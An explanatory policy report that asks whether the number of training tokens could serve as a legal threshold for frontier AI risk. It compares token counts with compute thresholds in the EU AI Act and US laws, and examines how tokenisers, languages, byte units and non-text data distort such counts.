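# Can training data volume serve as a regulatory proxy for the risks of frontier AI models?

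## What would it mean to regulate AI models by the amount of data they were trained on?

General-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, get their abilities by processing very large amounts of text and other data. Developers measure this data in tokens, which are units of input that are often words or parts of words. A token threshold would impose legal duties on the developer of any model trained on more than a set number of tokens. Those duties might include notifying the government or testing the model for dangerous abilities. Existing rules of this type are mostly based on the amount of computation used in training instead of the amount of data. The EU's AI Act takes this approach, as did a US executive order that President Trump later revoked.

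Thresholds are common in other fields. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a fixed value and gives more scrutiny to whatever exceeds it. US law limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million, and it puts banks with $250 billion or more in assets under closer supervision. The lead limit measures the harmful substance itself, whereas regulators count a bank's assets because they stand in for the damage its collapse could do. Like bank assets, a token count would be a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for one that is hard to measure.

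Regulators need a proxy for AI risk largely because they have to choose which models to examine before knowing what those models can do. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, argues that oversight has to begin before a model's release, since some harms may be severe or irreversible afterwards. But a model can't be tested before it exists, and testing it thoroughly once it does is expensive.

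### Parameters, tokens and compute

A model consists mainly of parameters, adjustable numbers that determine its output. In pre-training, the first and usually largest phase, the model receives passages of text and predicts each next token. The training program compares the prediction with the real token and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Researchers call the average error the loss. After trillions of these predictions, the model has learned grammar, facts and programming languages, among other things.

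In post-training, the stage after pretraining, developers tune the model on selected examples or use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people or automatic checks score highly.

Both phases use compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Compute is a total, like the distance a car has travelled, rather than a speed. One Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, running at its full rated speed would perform about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week.

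A short formula connects the three quantities:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed in training, counting repeats. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change takes about four more.

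Training a model with 100 billion parameters (10¹¹) on 10 trillion tokens (10¹³) takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The table varies each factor in turn.

| Parameters | Tokens seen | Approximate compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 10 trillion | 6 × 10²² FLOP |
| 100 billion | 10 trillion | 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 200 billion | 10 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 200 billion | 5 trillion | 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

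A token threshold would treat the first three models alike because they have identical token counts. But the third took 200 times as much compute as the first, and it is the only one of the three above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

The approximation holds up well in practice. For Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the formula and 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a more detailed calculation, a gap of about 6%. The formula's figure implies roughly 15.6 trillion tokens. Many recent models have a "mixture of experts" design, in which the model uses only some of its parameters for any given token, and P should include only those.

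In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) expect developers to aim for the ratio of parameters (P) to training data (D) that yields the best model for a given budget. If every developer used the same ratio, a token threshold and a compute threshold would cover mostly the same models. The choice of threshold matters when developers depart from that ratio, for instance by training a small model on an unusually large amount of text.

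The formula also implies that post-training may add little to a token count. Heim and Koessler estimate that fine-tuning, or further training on selected examples, usually takes around 1% of pre-training compute, which means around 1% more tokens for a model of fixed size. Yet they cite estimates that post-training improvements can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. The compute share has since grown in at least some models. Erben and colleagues report about 20% for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model.

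### A filter or a verdict

The law could use a threshold for training tokens as a filter or as a verdict. Under a filter, the developer of a model that crosses the threshold must notify the regulator and test the model, and what happens next depends on the results. Under a verdict, the law treats the model as dangerous on that basis alone, and the developer must restrict it or keep it off the market.

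Most defenders of compute thresholds want to use them only as an initial filter. Heim and Koessler argue that cruder proxies should trigger less burdensome and less final duties. They would let a crude threshold trigger a few precautions, provided developers can drop them if testing shows they were unnecessary. The US Environmental Protection Agency assesses ecological risks in a similar way. It first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration, and carries out a fuller study only if it does.

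In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) make the filter the first stage of a larger scheme. Compute identifies which models to examine further, and capability tests, which are a closer proxy for risk, then serve as the main trigger for safety measures. Direct estimates of risk would be the ideal basis for decisions, but they are still too unreliable to use alone. If token counts have a place in this scheme, it is at the first stage, alongside compute.

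*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), a position paper, describes a split among researchers over whether regulators should use compute thresholds at all. Some, notably Sara Hooker, hold that regulators should avoid them because compute is a poor proxy for risk, while others would use them only together with measures closer to risk. Hooker's objection is strongest against using a threshold as a verdict on a model's risk, but it has some force against using one as a filter to decide which models to examine. A model below the threshold is not examined further, so it is in effect treated as safe. The remedy is to give regulators a separate way to pick up models that the threshold missed.

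### From data to capability to risk

Heim and Koessler describe the case for compute as a chain of correlations in which more compute goes with lower loss, lower loss with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. The correlations are imperfect, and Heim and Koessler conclude that compute is "a very crude proxy for risk". The case for data relies on the same chain but starts from only one of the two factors that make up compute.

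If data is linked to risk only through a chain of imperfect correlations, the overall correlation can be much weaker than any single link. Suppose, for illustration, that data correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, each at 0.8, where 1 is a perfect correlation. If the relationships are linear and the errors at each link are independent, data and risk correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5. Data would then account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk.

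The link between data and loss fails when the model is too small to use more text or the text is poor. Heim and Koessler note that more data does not guarantee better performance if its quality is low, and that good data can make up for a smaller amount. They add that no standard measure of data quality exists, so a regulator could not easily adjust the count for quality.

Loss, in turn, is an imperfect guide to what a model can do. It tends to fall smoothly as training grows, while particular abilities can appear abruptly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Early versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and scores rose well above chance only at around 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to the scoring, since a test that accepts only exact answers hides gradual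 progress. Even if they are right, correct answers are often what matter in practice, and a smooth loss curve does not show a regulator when a model will start to produce them.

A model's risk depends on more than its capability. Koessler and colleagues define risk as the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm. Both depend on how many people want to misuse a model, whether it helps defenders more than attackers, and how well institutions cope when something goes wrong. Two equally capable models can pose quite different risks if one has a few hundred users and the other hundreds of millions. In some industries regulators can limit risk directly. Under US aviation guidance, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. AI has no comparable record of past failures from which to calculate such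 a number, so regulators use proxies instead.

### What a good proxy has to do

Heim and Koessler, the California working group and the law journal article each list properties that a regulatory measure should have. Their lists overlap heavily and reduce to five questions we can ask about data, compute or a capability test.

- Does it track capability? A proxy can never follow risk more closely than the chain allows, but it should at least put the more capable models above the less capable ones most of the time.
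- Is it known before deployment? Some duties, such as protecting a model from theft during training, are useless if the developer learns of them afterwards. Data does well here. Erben and colleagues estimate that developers know the amount of training data one to three months before training begins, though their plans can still change.
- Can outsiders verify it? The California working group cites an earlier AI rule in New York, under which companies decided for themselves whether they were covered, and warns that such rules can lead to widespread non-compliance. The owners of data centres can check how much computing a customer used without seeing the model or its data, but they have no such view of a dataset. Opinions differ on how serious this is. The working group warns that the size of the training data "may be entirely unobservable" to outsiders, while Heim and Koessler, in what they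 call a first-pass ranking, rate the amount and quality of data medium to high for external verification. The working group's view seems the more realistic for developers who keep their datasets secret.
- Is it hard to game? A developer who cuts compute, with the same methods, generally gets a weaker model, so evasion has a price. A developer can lower a benchmark score on purpose at little cost. For a token count, the issue is whether a developer can reduce the number without giving up much capability.
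- Does it spare small developers? Compute costs money, so a high compute threshold mostly reaches rich companies. Heim and Koessler put the cost of 10²⁵ FLOP at about $7 million in 2024, for the computing in the final training run alone. At that rate the 100-billion-parameter model in the table would cost about $4.2 million, and the 1-billion-parameter model about $42,000. A threshold of 10 trillion tokens would cover both.

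No measure does well on every question. According to the NeurIPS position paper, the central trade-off is that training compute is easy to measure reliably but may predict risk poorly, whereas figures on how people use a released model may reflect risk well but are hard to collect and arrive late. The tests can also conflict, since a rule that exempts every small developer will miss any that builds a dangerous model.

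### Two ways to be wrong

A threshold produces a false positive when it selects a model that poses no serious risk, and a false negative when it misses one that does. If 10 of 200 models are dangerous and a threshold selects 40 models, including 8 of the dangerous ones, it produces 32 false positives and 2 false negatives. Regulators would then evaluate 32 harmless models if the threshold is a filter, or restrict them if it is a verdict. The two missed models would stay in circulation either way.

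Lowering the threshold means that regulators miss fewer dangerous models but evaluate more harmless ones. This is often worthwhile when the threshold serves as a filter, since an unnecessary evaluation does less damage than an overlooked weapon-design tool. But evaluators are scarce. Erben and colleagues suggest aiming a threshold at the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Their forecast of how many models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007, so a regulator could not be sure how much work a given threshold would create.

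No practical adjustment can eliminate every false negative. The law journal article describes MegaSyn, a program for designing drug molecules. When researchers had it search for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical agents and new compounds predicted to be at least as toxic. Specialised models like this can need very little training compared with a large language model. A token threshold low enough to include them would probably also cover nearly every general-purpose language model, so it would not help a regulator choose which models to regulate.

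## Where does data volume already appear in AI law?

None of the main AI laws in the European Union and the United States contains a token threshold. Any numerical threshold that triggers duties under these laws is an amount of compute. The EU's AI Act does allow officials to consider data volume when deciding whether a model poses systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models. The EU and California also require developers to disclose some information about how much data they used, so that the public and copyright holders can learn what went into a model.

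### How the EU defines a general-purpose model

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models in two tiers. Every provider (whoever develops a model and puts it on the market) must publish a summary of the training content, and most must also keep technical documentation. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

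Data volume first appears in the definition that determines whether a model falls in the lower tier. Article 3(63), which the online edition of *Annex XI* reproduces, defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition includes models trained with "a large amount of data". The Act gives no number for "large" and mentions data only as an example, so a model that could do a wide range of tasks after training on very little text would still qualify.

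A developer can't easily tell from this wording whether the law applies to its model, so the Commission issued guidelines in July 2025. According to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026), the guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it generates text, images or video. The Commission therefore turned a phrase about data into a compute threshold. A small model can fall below this threshold even if it was trained on a large amount of data, as the 1-billion-parameter model in the earlier table does with its 10 trillion tokens.

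### A presumption for compute, discretion for data

*Article 51* of the EU AI Act sets out two routes by which a model can enter the upper tier. The first is for models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. *Recital 111*, part of the Act's non-binding preamble, justifies using compute by describing it as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" when the Act took effect. The total includes compute used for pre-training, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning.

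A legal presumption lets an authority infer a hard-to-prove fact from one that is easier to prove, unless the other side can show that the inference is wrong. Here the Commission doesn't have to demonstrate that a model is highly capable. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The provider can then argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model stays in the upper tier.

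The second route is designation. The Commission can place a model in the upper tier by its own decision, with or without an alert from a scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models on the first route. Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria that the Commission has to take into account:

- the number of parameters;
- "the quality or size of the data set, for example measured through tokens";
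- training compute, or related figures such as the cost, duration or energy use of training;
- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, along with the model's autonomy and the tools it can use;
- reach among businesses in the EU;
- the number of registered end-users.

This is the only place in the Act where the number of tokens affects how a model is classified, and the criterion is discretionary. The Commission must consider the data set, but it can designate a model trained on little data and is never obliged to designate one because of the amount of data. Providers don't have to notify anyone when a data set reaches a certain size. The Commission itself has to notice the model, collect the evidence and justify its decision.

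Training a hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer has to notify the Commission, and the model is in the upper tier unless the developer can rebut the presumption. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes only about 9.6 × 10²³ FLOP, so its developer does not have to notify the Commission, despite using four times as much data. The Commission could still designate the smaller model, but it would need to conclude that the model is equivalent to the most advanced ones, and the 20 trillion tokens would be one consideration among several.

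Only one criterion in Annex XIII has a numerical threshold. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market because of its reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. So lawmakers were willing to set a fixed figure in the annex, but they did not set one for tokens.

The data criterion may also add less than its separate listing suggests, because officials who know a model's compute and parameter count can already work out how many tokens it processed. If a provider reports 40 billion parameters and 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the model has processed about 10 trillion tokens. Officials can't tell from this calculation how many of those tokens were repeats or how good the text was. Knowing the size of the data set would help them estimate the repeats. Information about quality would be more valuable, but the Act doesn't specify how to measure it.

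This vagueness is workable in a discretionary criterion, because officials who suspect that a small, carefully chosen data set has produced an unusually capable model can take that into account without first settling on a formula. An automatic threshold would need a precise rule for which tokens to count, and that rule would have to apply in the same way to every developer.

The European Commission has given little sign that it sees data volume as an important part of the assessment. Its published answers to questions about general-purpose models give examples of the criteria it might use to designate one: capability evaluations, the number of users, scalability and access to tools. The list is only illustrative, but it omits data. Recital 111 does mention the "quality or size of the training data set", though not tokens, and calls for an "overall assessment" of the criteria.

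### Has the EU changed the threshold or designated a model?

The threshold has stayed at 10²⁵ FLOP. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged a change, but the Commission had not committed to one. Observers expected tens of models to exceed the threshold in the following months. In July, the EU amended the AI Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission's consolidated text marks the passages that the Omnibus added or altered, and it shows no change to Article 51. Rijo still gave the figure as 10²⁵ in October.

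The Commission also appears not to have designated any model on the basis of Annex XIII so far. It has had little time to do so, since the rules on AI models became enforceable only on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). Later that month, ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot designated under the Digital Services Act (Stanciuc, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, 2026). But that is a separate law for online services, and its designations don't depend on how a model was trained.

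The EU might be able to set a token threshold without passing a new act. Under Article 51, the Commission must amend the thresholds, and supplement benchmarks and indicators, when technology makes this necessary. It does this through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that it adopts under powers in an existing law. The Commission interprets this as allowing it to adjust the compute figure, introduce additional thresholds, or do both. Article 52 also allows it to specify and update the criteria in Annex XIII, which could mean setting a specific number of tokens. However, Recital 111 sets a demanding standard for any such change, which is that thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk.

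### What developers must report about their data

Annex XI, which governs technical documentation, requires providers to record several facts that would help a regulator judge the scale of a training run, including the number of parameters, the compute used, and information on the data, such as its type and origin, how it was cleaned and filtered, and "the number of data points". Providers prepare this documentation for national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Act exempts some open-source models from this requirement. The European Commission (2025) published a voluntary Code of Practice to help providers comply, and its transparency chapter covers the same duties.

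A data point, however, can be a message, a web page, a book or an image, so the number of data points does not determine the number of tokens. A million messages of 20 tokens each come to 20 million tokens, whereas a million books of 100,000 tokens each come to 100 billion. A regulator could better estimate the number of tokens seen in training from the parameter and compute figures in the same documentation.

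The public summary does use tokens as a unit. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the format and is mandatory for all providers, including those of open-source models. Providers tick one of three boxes to give the estimated amount of each type of content.

| Type of data | Lowest band | Middle band | Highest band |
|---|---|---|---|
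| Text | Under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens | Over 10 trillion tokens |
| Images | Under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | Over 1 billion |
| Audio | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours |
| Video | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours |

The middle band for text spans a factor of 10,000, so a model trained on 2 billion tokens and one trained on 9 trillion would fall in the same band. The top band has no upper limit. Providers may instead give an approximate size in another unit, and they may leave continually changing data sets out of the estimate. Explaining how they divided the text into tokens is optional.

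These bands are not risk classes, even though they rise in steps and only large training runs reach the top one. The hypothetical 8-billion-parameter model, trained on 20 trillion tokens, is in the highest band, yet it used less than a tenth of the compute that triggers the presumption of systemic risk. The hypothetical 400-billion-parameter model is over that threshold, although it is only in the middle band.

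According to the Commission's notice on the template, the summary should help copyright holders find out what providers used and enforce their rights. The notice also mentions people whose personal data may be in the training set, companies that want to check the diversity of the data before building on a model, and users who want to know whether a provider trained on their data. It comes closest to safety when it hopes that researchers will be able to evaluate a model's limitations and "the potential risks and harms associated with the data used". It never connects the bands with the classification of systemic risk.

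The bands are deliberately wide to protect trade secrets. Under Recital 107 of the Act, the summary should be comprehensive in scope without being technically detailed, so the notice limits disclosure of size to "three very broad ranges" for each type of data. This may be enough for rightsholders. A novelist who wants to know whether a company used pirated books gains little from learning that the data set had 14 trillion tokens instead of 12 trillion, but a regulator with a threshold at 13 trillion would need to know which figure was correct.

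The summary also comes late, since a provider does not have to publish it until the model goes on the EU market. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027. The compute rule, in contrast, requires notification as soon as the provider knows that a model will cross the threshold, which may be before training starts. A token threshold meant to give regulators time to examine a model before release would need a similarly early notification requirement.

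When a company adapts another developer's model so extensively that it becomes the legal provider of the new version, its summary covers only the data used for the modification. A company that further trained a powerful model on 500 million tokens would tick the lowest box, even if the original developer had trained the model on trillions. The summary has to name the original model, so a reader can trace the rest of the data, but sorting models by the ticked box alone would put this one among the smallest.

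Providers have reasons to fill in the form honestly. The AI Office can check whether they have done so correctly and order corrections, and fines can reach 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, according to the notice, the office will not check whether specific works were in the training data.

### Disclosure and thresholds in the United States

California's AB 2013, passed in 2024, is a comparable disclosure law. It requires developers of generative AI systems to post high-level summaries of their data sets. These must include the number of data points, the sources, the presence of copyrighted or personal material, and any use of synthetic data (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*). As with Annex XI, a count of data points can't be converted into tokens unless the developer also gives their average length. The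 law requires only disclosure, so reporting more data points brings no additional duties.

Shen and colleagues doubt that outsiders can check such statements. A model may have memorised a passage without ever reproducing it, and even deliberate attempts to extract training data will recover only part of it. The same text may also appear in several sources. Nobody can therefore count a model's training data by querying the model. The passages an investigator recovers would only set a minimum, probably far below the true total. For some disclosures, Shen and colleagues suggest, the push to verify may have to come from data workers or vendors who know that a company's account is false. The difficulty of checking matters much more for a threshold than for a disclosure law, because a developer just above the threshold would have a reason to report a lower number.

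The American laws that single out the most advanced models all define them by compute. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and reserves its strictest rules for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York adopted the same compute threshold and revenue test when it amended its RAISE Act in March 2026. The amendment also dropped a clause on distilled models, which are trained on the outputs of other models. Illinois followed with SB 315. In Congress, a bipartisan House discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, uses the same compute threshold, as the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) notes.

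The Center, a think tank, criticizes all these definitions. It argues that the 10²⁶ threshold has no strong technical basis and will soon cover far more models than lawmakers intended. The first model to pass it, Grok 3, came out in February 2025. The research group Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above that threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The Center also objects that developers are learning to get the same capability from less compute, and that newer reasoning models use much of their compute after training, when they answer questions.

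Switching to tokens would not obviously solve either problem. A fixed token threshold would also cover more and more models if training sets kept growing, and a count of training data leaves out what a model does when answering. The Center wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests advanced models, write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly, and does not propose a token threshold.

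US policy came closest to using data as a trigger in a 2023 executive order, since revoked, that set a lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences than for other models. The lower threshold depended on the kind of data, and the amount mattered only because processing more data takes more compute.

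## What exactly is counted when training tokens are counted?

Tokens are the pieces into which a program called a tokeniser cuts text. Developers choose or build their own tokenisers, and two tokenisers can cut the same page into very different numbers of tokens. A token count therefore depends on both the amount of training data and the tokeniser the developer used.

### How a tokeniser works

Most current language models split text into tokens using a method called byte-pair encoding. *SuperBPE* (Liu, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) explains it step by step. The algorithm takes a sample of text and splits it at the spaces, so that no token can extend beyond one word. It then breaks the words into bytes, the units in which computers store text (one byte for each plain English letter). Next it finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often, say "t" and "he", and merges them into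 a new token, "the", everywhere in the sample. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer chose, often between 100,000 and 250,000 entries. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare words remain split into several.

A standard tokeniser of this kind cuts the sentence "By the way, I am a fan of the Milky Way." into 13 tokens, one for each word and punctuation mark:

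By | the | way | , | I | am | a | fan | of | the | Milky | Way | .

Liu and colleagues' SuperBPE runs the same algorithm but drops the rule about spaces partway through, so a frequent phrase such as "by the way" can become a single token. It splits the same 40-byte sentence into 7 tokens.

A larger vocabulary also fits more text into each token, but on Liu and colleagues' test text, standard tokenisers improved little beyond about 50,000 entries. At 200,000 entries they averaged 4.45 bytes per token, and even a vocabulary containing every word could not exceed 4.68, the average word length in that text. SuperBPE, whose tokens can span several words, reached 6.63 with the same vocabulary size. At these rates, a data set of 10 trillion tokens under the standard tokeniser would contain 6.7 trillion under SuperBPE.

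Liu and colleagues trained models with 8 billion parameters on equal compute, and the model using the most compact version of SuperBPE beat the one using the standard tokeniser by an average of 3.1 percentage points across 30 tests. A slightly less compact version led to a 4-point gain. Some of the improvement may come from training on more text, since the same compute covers more pages when each page has fewer tokens. Whatever the cause, a developer could cut its token count by a third and end up with a better model, which is a serious weakness in a number meant to trigger legal duties.

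### The same text in other languages and other models

Developers usually train tokenisers on mostly English text, so the tokenisers cut other languages into smaller pieces. *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues, 2023) compared 17 tokenisers on 2,000 sentences in 200 languages. The tokeniser that ChatGPT and GPT-4 used at the time split "Have a great day!" into 5 tokens and its Italian translation into 9. Shan, a language of Myanmar, needed 15 times as many tokens as English for the same content.

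The gap has since narrowed for many languages. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) found that Marathi takes 5.04 times as many tokens as English with GPT-4's tokeniser, which has about 100,000 entries, but 1.82 times as many with that of the later GPT-4o, which has about 200,000. Odia, another Indian language, still takes five times as many tokens as English with GPT-4o's tokeniser, but 1.43 times as many with one that the Indian company Sarvam built for Indian languages.

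Vocabulary size explains only part of this. Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3 both have vocabularies of about 128,000 entries, yet *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages* (Ovcharov, 2026) found that they split the Ukrainian word for "responsibility" into 4 and 8 tokens respectively. The text a tokeniser is trained on also matters a great deal. In *The Invisible Language Tax*, Serval (2026) trained small tokenisers that differed only in how much French their training samples contained. French text took about 1.8 times as many tokens as English when the sample contained no French, and 1.17 times as many when a quarter of it was French.

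Most training sets contain far more English than Marathi, so the effect on a whole data set is smaller than these ratios suggest. Suppose a data set would contain 10 trillion tokens if it were all in English, but a tenth of its content is in Marathi. GPT-4's tokeniser would produce about 14 trillion tokens and GPT-4o's about 10.8 trillion.

English counts vary as well. Serval ran the same English news articles through seven tokenisers in use in 2026. Six of them each produced between 52,000 and 54,000 tokens, while the one in the newest Claude models produced 84,000. Anthropic, which develops Claude, had switched tokenisers with an earlier model, and the same input can now produce up to 1.35 times as many tokens, according to its announcement *Claude Opus 4.7*. Anthropic's *Migration guide* puts the increase at roughly 30% for Claude Fable 5, which kept the new tokeniser. Such a change could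 raise the count for a data set from 8 trillion tokens to 10.8 trillion, moving it into the EU's highest size band with no added text.

Anthropic says its new tokeniser, which raised the token count, improves how the model processes text. SuperBPE is also an improvement, but it lowered the count, so a regulator can't tell from the count which model has the better tokeniser.

Outsiders would struggle to correct for these differences. Arimbur and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Google's Gemini because neither has a public tokeniser. Serval got around this for Claude by sending nearly 8,000 sentences to Anthropic's token-counting service, but Anthropic says the service's counts are estimates.

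### Would bytes be a better unit?

Counting bytes would avoid dependence on the tokeniser, because a text file has the same number of bytes whichever tokeniser is used. Anyone who has the file can check the count. The draft form in the European AI Office's *Template for summary of training data* (2025) asked for the amount of text in "tokens or bytes", but the final version kept tokens as the main unit.

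Bytes would also work as a unit for models that have no tokeniser. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, trained models that process text one byte at a time, with a vocabulary of 256. A typical token holds about four bytes, so a developer that reported every byte as a token would declare about four times as many tokens as a competitor with the same text. Other models process bytes in groups. *Entropy-Driven Pre-Tokenization for Byte-Pair Encoding* (2025) describes one, the Byte Latent Transformer, in which a small helper model sets where each group ends, based on how hard the next byte is to predict. At 8 billion parameters, the Byte Latent Transformer performs about as well as ordinary models. A different helper model could produce a different number of groups from the same text, so groups are no more consistent a unit than tokens.

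Byte counts are also flawed, because they depend on the language and the character encoding. Petrov and colleagues found that the same text takes over four times as many bytes in Burmese or Tibetan as in Chinese. UTF-8, the usual encoding, uses one to four bytes for each character code, whereas UTF-32 always uses four. Saving a plain English file in UTF-32 instead of UTF-8 would quadruple its size, so a law that counted bytes would have to name the encoding.

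A threshold in bytes would also treat byte models and token models differently. Wang and colleagues found that, for a given amount of compute, the best byte models used roughly 1.5 to 3 times as much data relative to their size as the best token models. A byte model would therefore tend to be smaller than a token model trained on the same number of bytes.

Regulators could instead make every developer recount its data with one public tokeniser. Developers can at least disclose which tokeniser they used. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) reports 17 trillion tokens for its open Apertus 1.5 models, counted with a version of Tekken, a tokeniser from the French company Mistral. But any reference tokeniser would favour some languages. In Serval's tests, Khmer took 14 times as many tokens as English with Tekken and 2.4 times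 as many with the tokeniser of Google's Gemma 3.

For text, bytes in a fixed encoding seem a better legal unit than tokens. The same content would still take more bytes in some languages than in others, but the difference would be the same for every developer, and nobody could lower the count by designing a new tokeniser. The main drawback is that the formula for compute uses tokens, so officials who worked backwards from a model's compute to its data volume would need its average bytes per token to convert the result.

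Even then, the conversion could mislead them. Wang and colleagues merged bytes into groups of four for the first 30% of their byte models' training, so the models were trained on 1.9 times as much text as the number of units they processed would suggest.

### Images, sound, video and DNA

An image has no letters or words, so the developer decides how many tokens it becomes. A common method is to cut the image into square patches and treat each one as a token. An image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels becomes 1,024 tokens if the patches are 32 pixels wide and 4,096 if they are 16 pixels wide. At a fixed patch size, tripling the number of pixels also triples the number of tokens. Claude Opus 4.7 accepts images with more than three times as many pixels as earlier Claude models did.

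Developers also choose how many tokens to use for each second of sound and how many frames to take from each second of video. With DNA, a developer could give every base (one "letter" of the sequence) its own token, or use one token for each run of six. A model trained the first way would reach a token threshold with a sixth as much genetic data. This could matter for safety, since the revoked US executive order singled out models trained mainly on biological sequences.

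The EU template's counts of images and hours avoid these choices. They are easier to compare between developers, but they poorly reflect how much material the model processed, since a thumbnail counts as much as a detailed engineering diagram. Providers pick their own unit for anything else, which would include DNA.

Hours of video are even harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports the highest band for text, images, audio and video, but adds that the model learned from some of the audio and video through transcripts. An hour of speech at 150 words a minute is 9,000 words, or about 12,000 tokens. A million hours, where the highest band for audio and video begins, would be only 12 billion tokens as transcripts, about a thousandth of the 10 trillion tokens where the highest band for text begins.

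A regulator can't add hours and images to tokens without a conversion rate, and any rate would be somewhat arbitrary. A law would have to specify a rate or set a separate limit for each type of data.

### Which stages of training count?

Pre-training accounts for most of the collected text, and any definition would include it. The European Commission's template also covers fine-tuning and the other stages of post-training. It excludes material that a model only processes while in use, such as a document retrieved to answer a question, unless the model learns from it.

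Tokens are harder to count in reinforcement learning. The developer provides tasks, and the model generates its own practice text by writing multiple attempts at each. Suppose a developer has a million tasks of 500 tokens each, and the model makes 200 attempts at each task, averaging 10,000 tokens per attempt. The tasks total 500 million tokens, while the attempts total 2 trillion, or 4,000 times as many.

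The template doesn't settle which of these numbers to use. Its section on synthetic data covers the outputs of "another AI model", which would not obviously include a model's own attempts. The size bands apply to the data "after pre-processing and before the training of the model", which seems to exclude the attempts because they don't exist until training is under way. Copyright holders have little interest in these attempts, but a safety regulator would have more reason to ask about them because training on them can add a good deal of capability.

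Counting every generated token would reflect the computation used, but it would also make a model that writes long-winded attempts appear to have learned from more data than one that reaches the same answers briefly. Counting only the tasks would make a very large training run look tiny. Regulators would learn more from both figures than from either one alone.

Models are not trained to predict every token they process. The Swiss National AI Institute skipped the prediction for about one token in 50 to make Apertus less likely to memorise long passages. If it did so throughout the 17 trillion training tokens, the model processed some 340 billion tokens that it was never trained to predict. That share is small, but developers who fine-tune a model often skip the user's entire question and train only on the answer.

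### Changing data and shared summaries

The Commission's template lets providers leave "dynamic datasets" out of their size estimates but doesn't define the term where it grants the exemption. The term might cover a stream of newly published web pages, conversations with users, or even the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning. The exemption is reasonable in a public summary because a provider can't give the final size of a collection that is still growing. But under a token threshold, it would encourage developers to stream data that they would otherwise store and count.

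Several models can share one summary if the information would be identical for each. The Apertus summary covers four models, a basic and an instruction-following version at each of two sizes (8 billion and 70 billion parameters). If both sizes went through the 17 trillion tokens once, the larger needed about 7.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost nine times as much as the smaller, which needed about 8.2 × 10²³.

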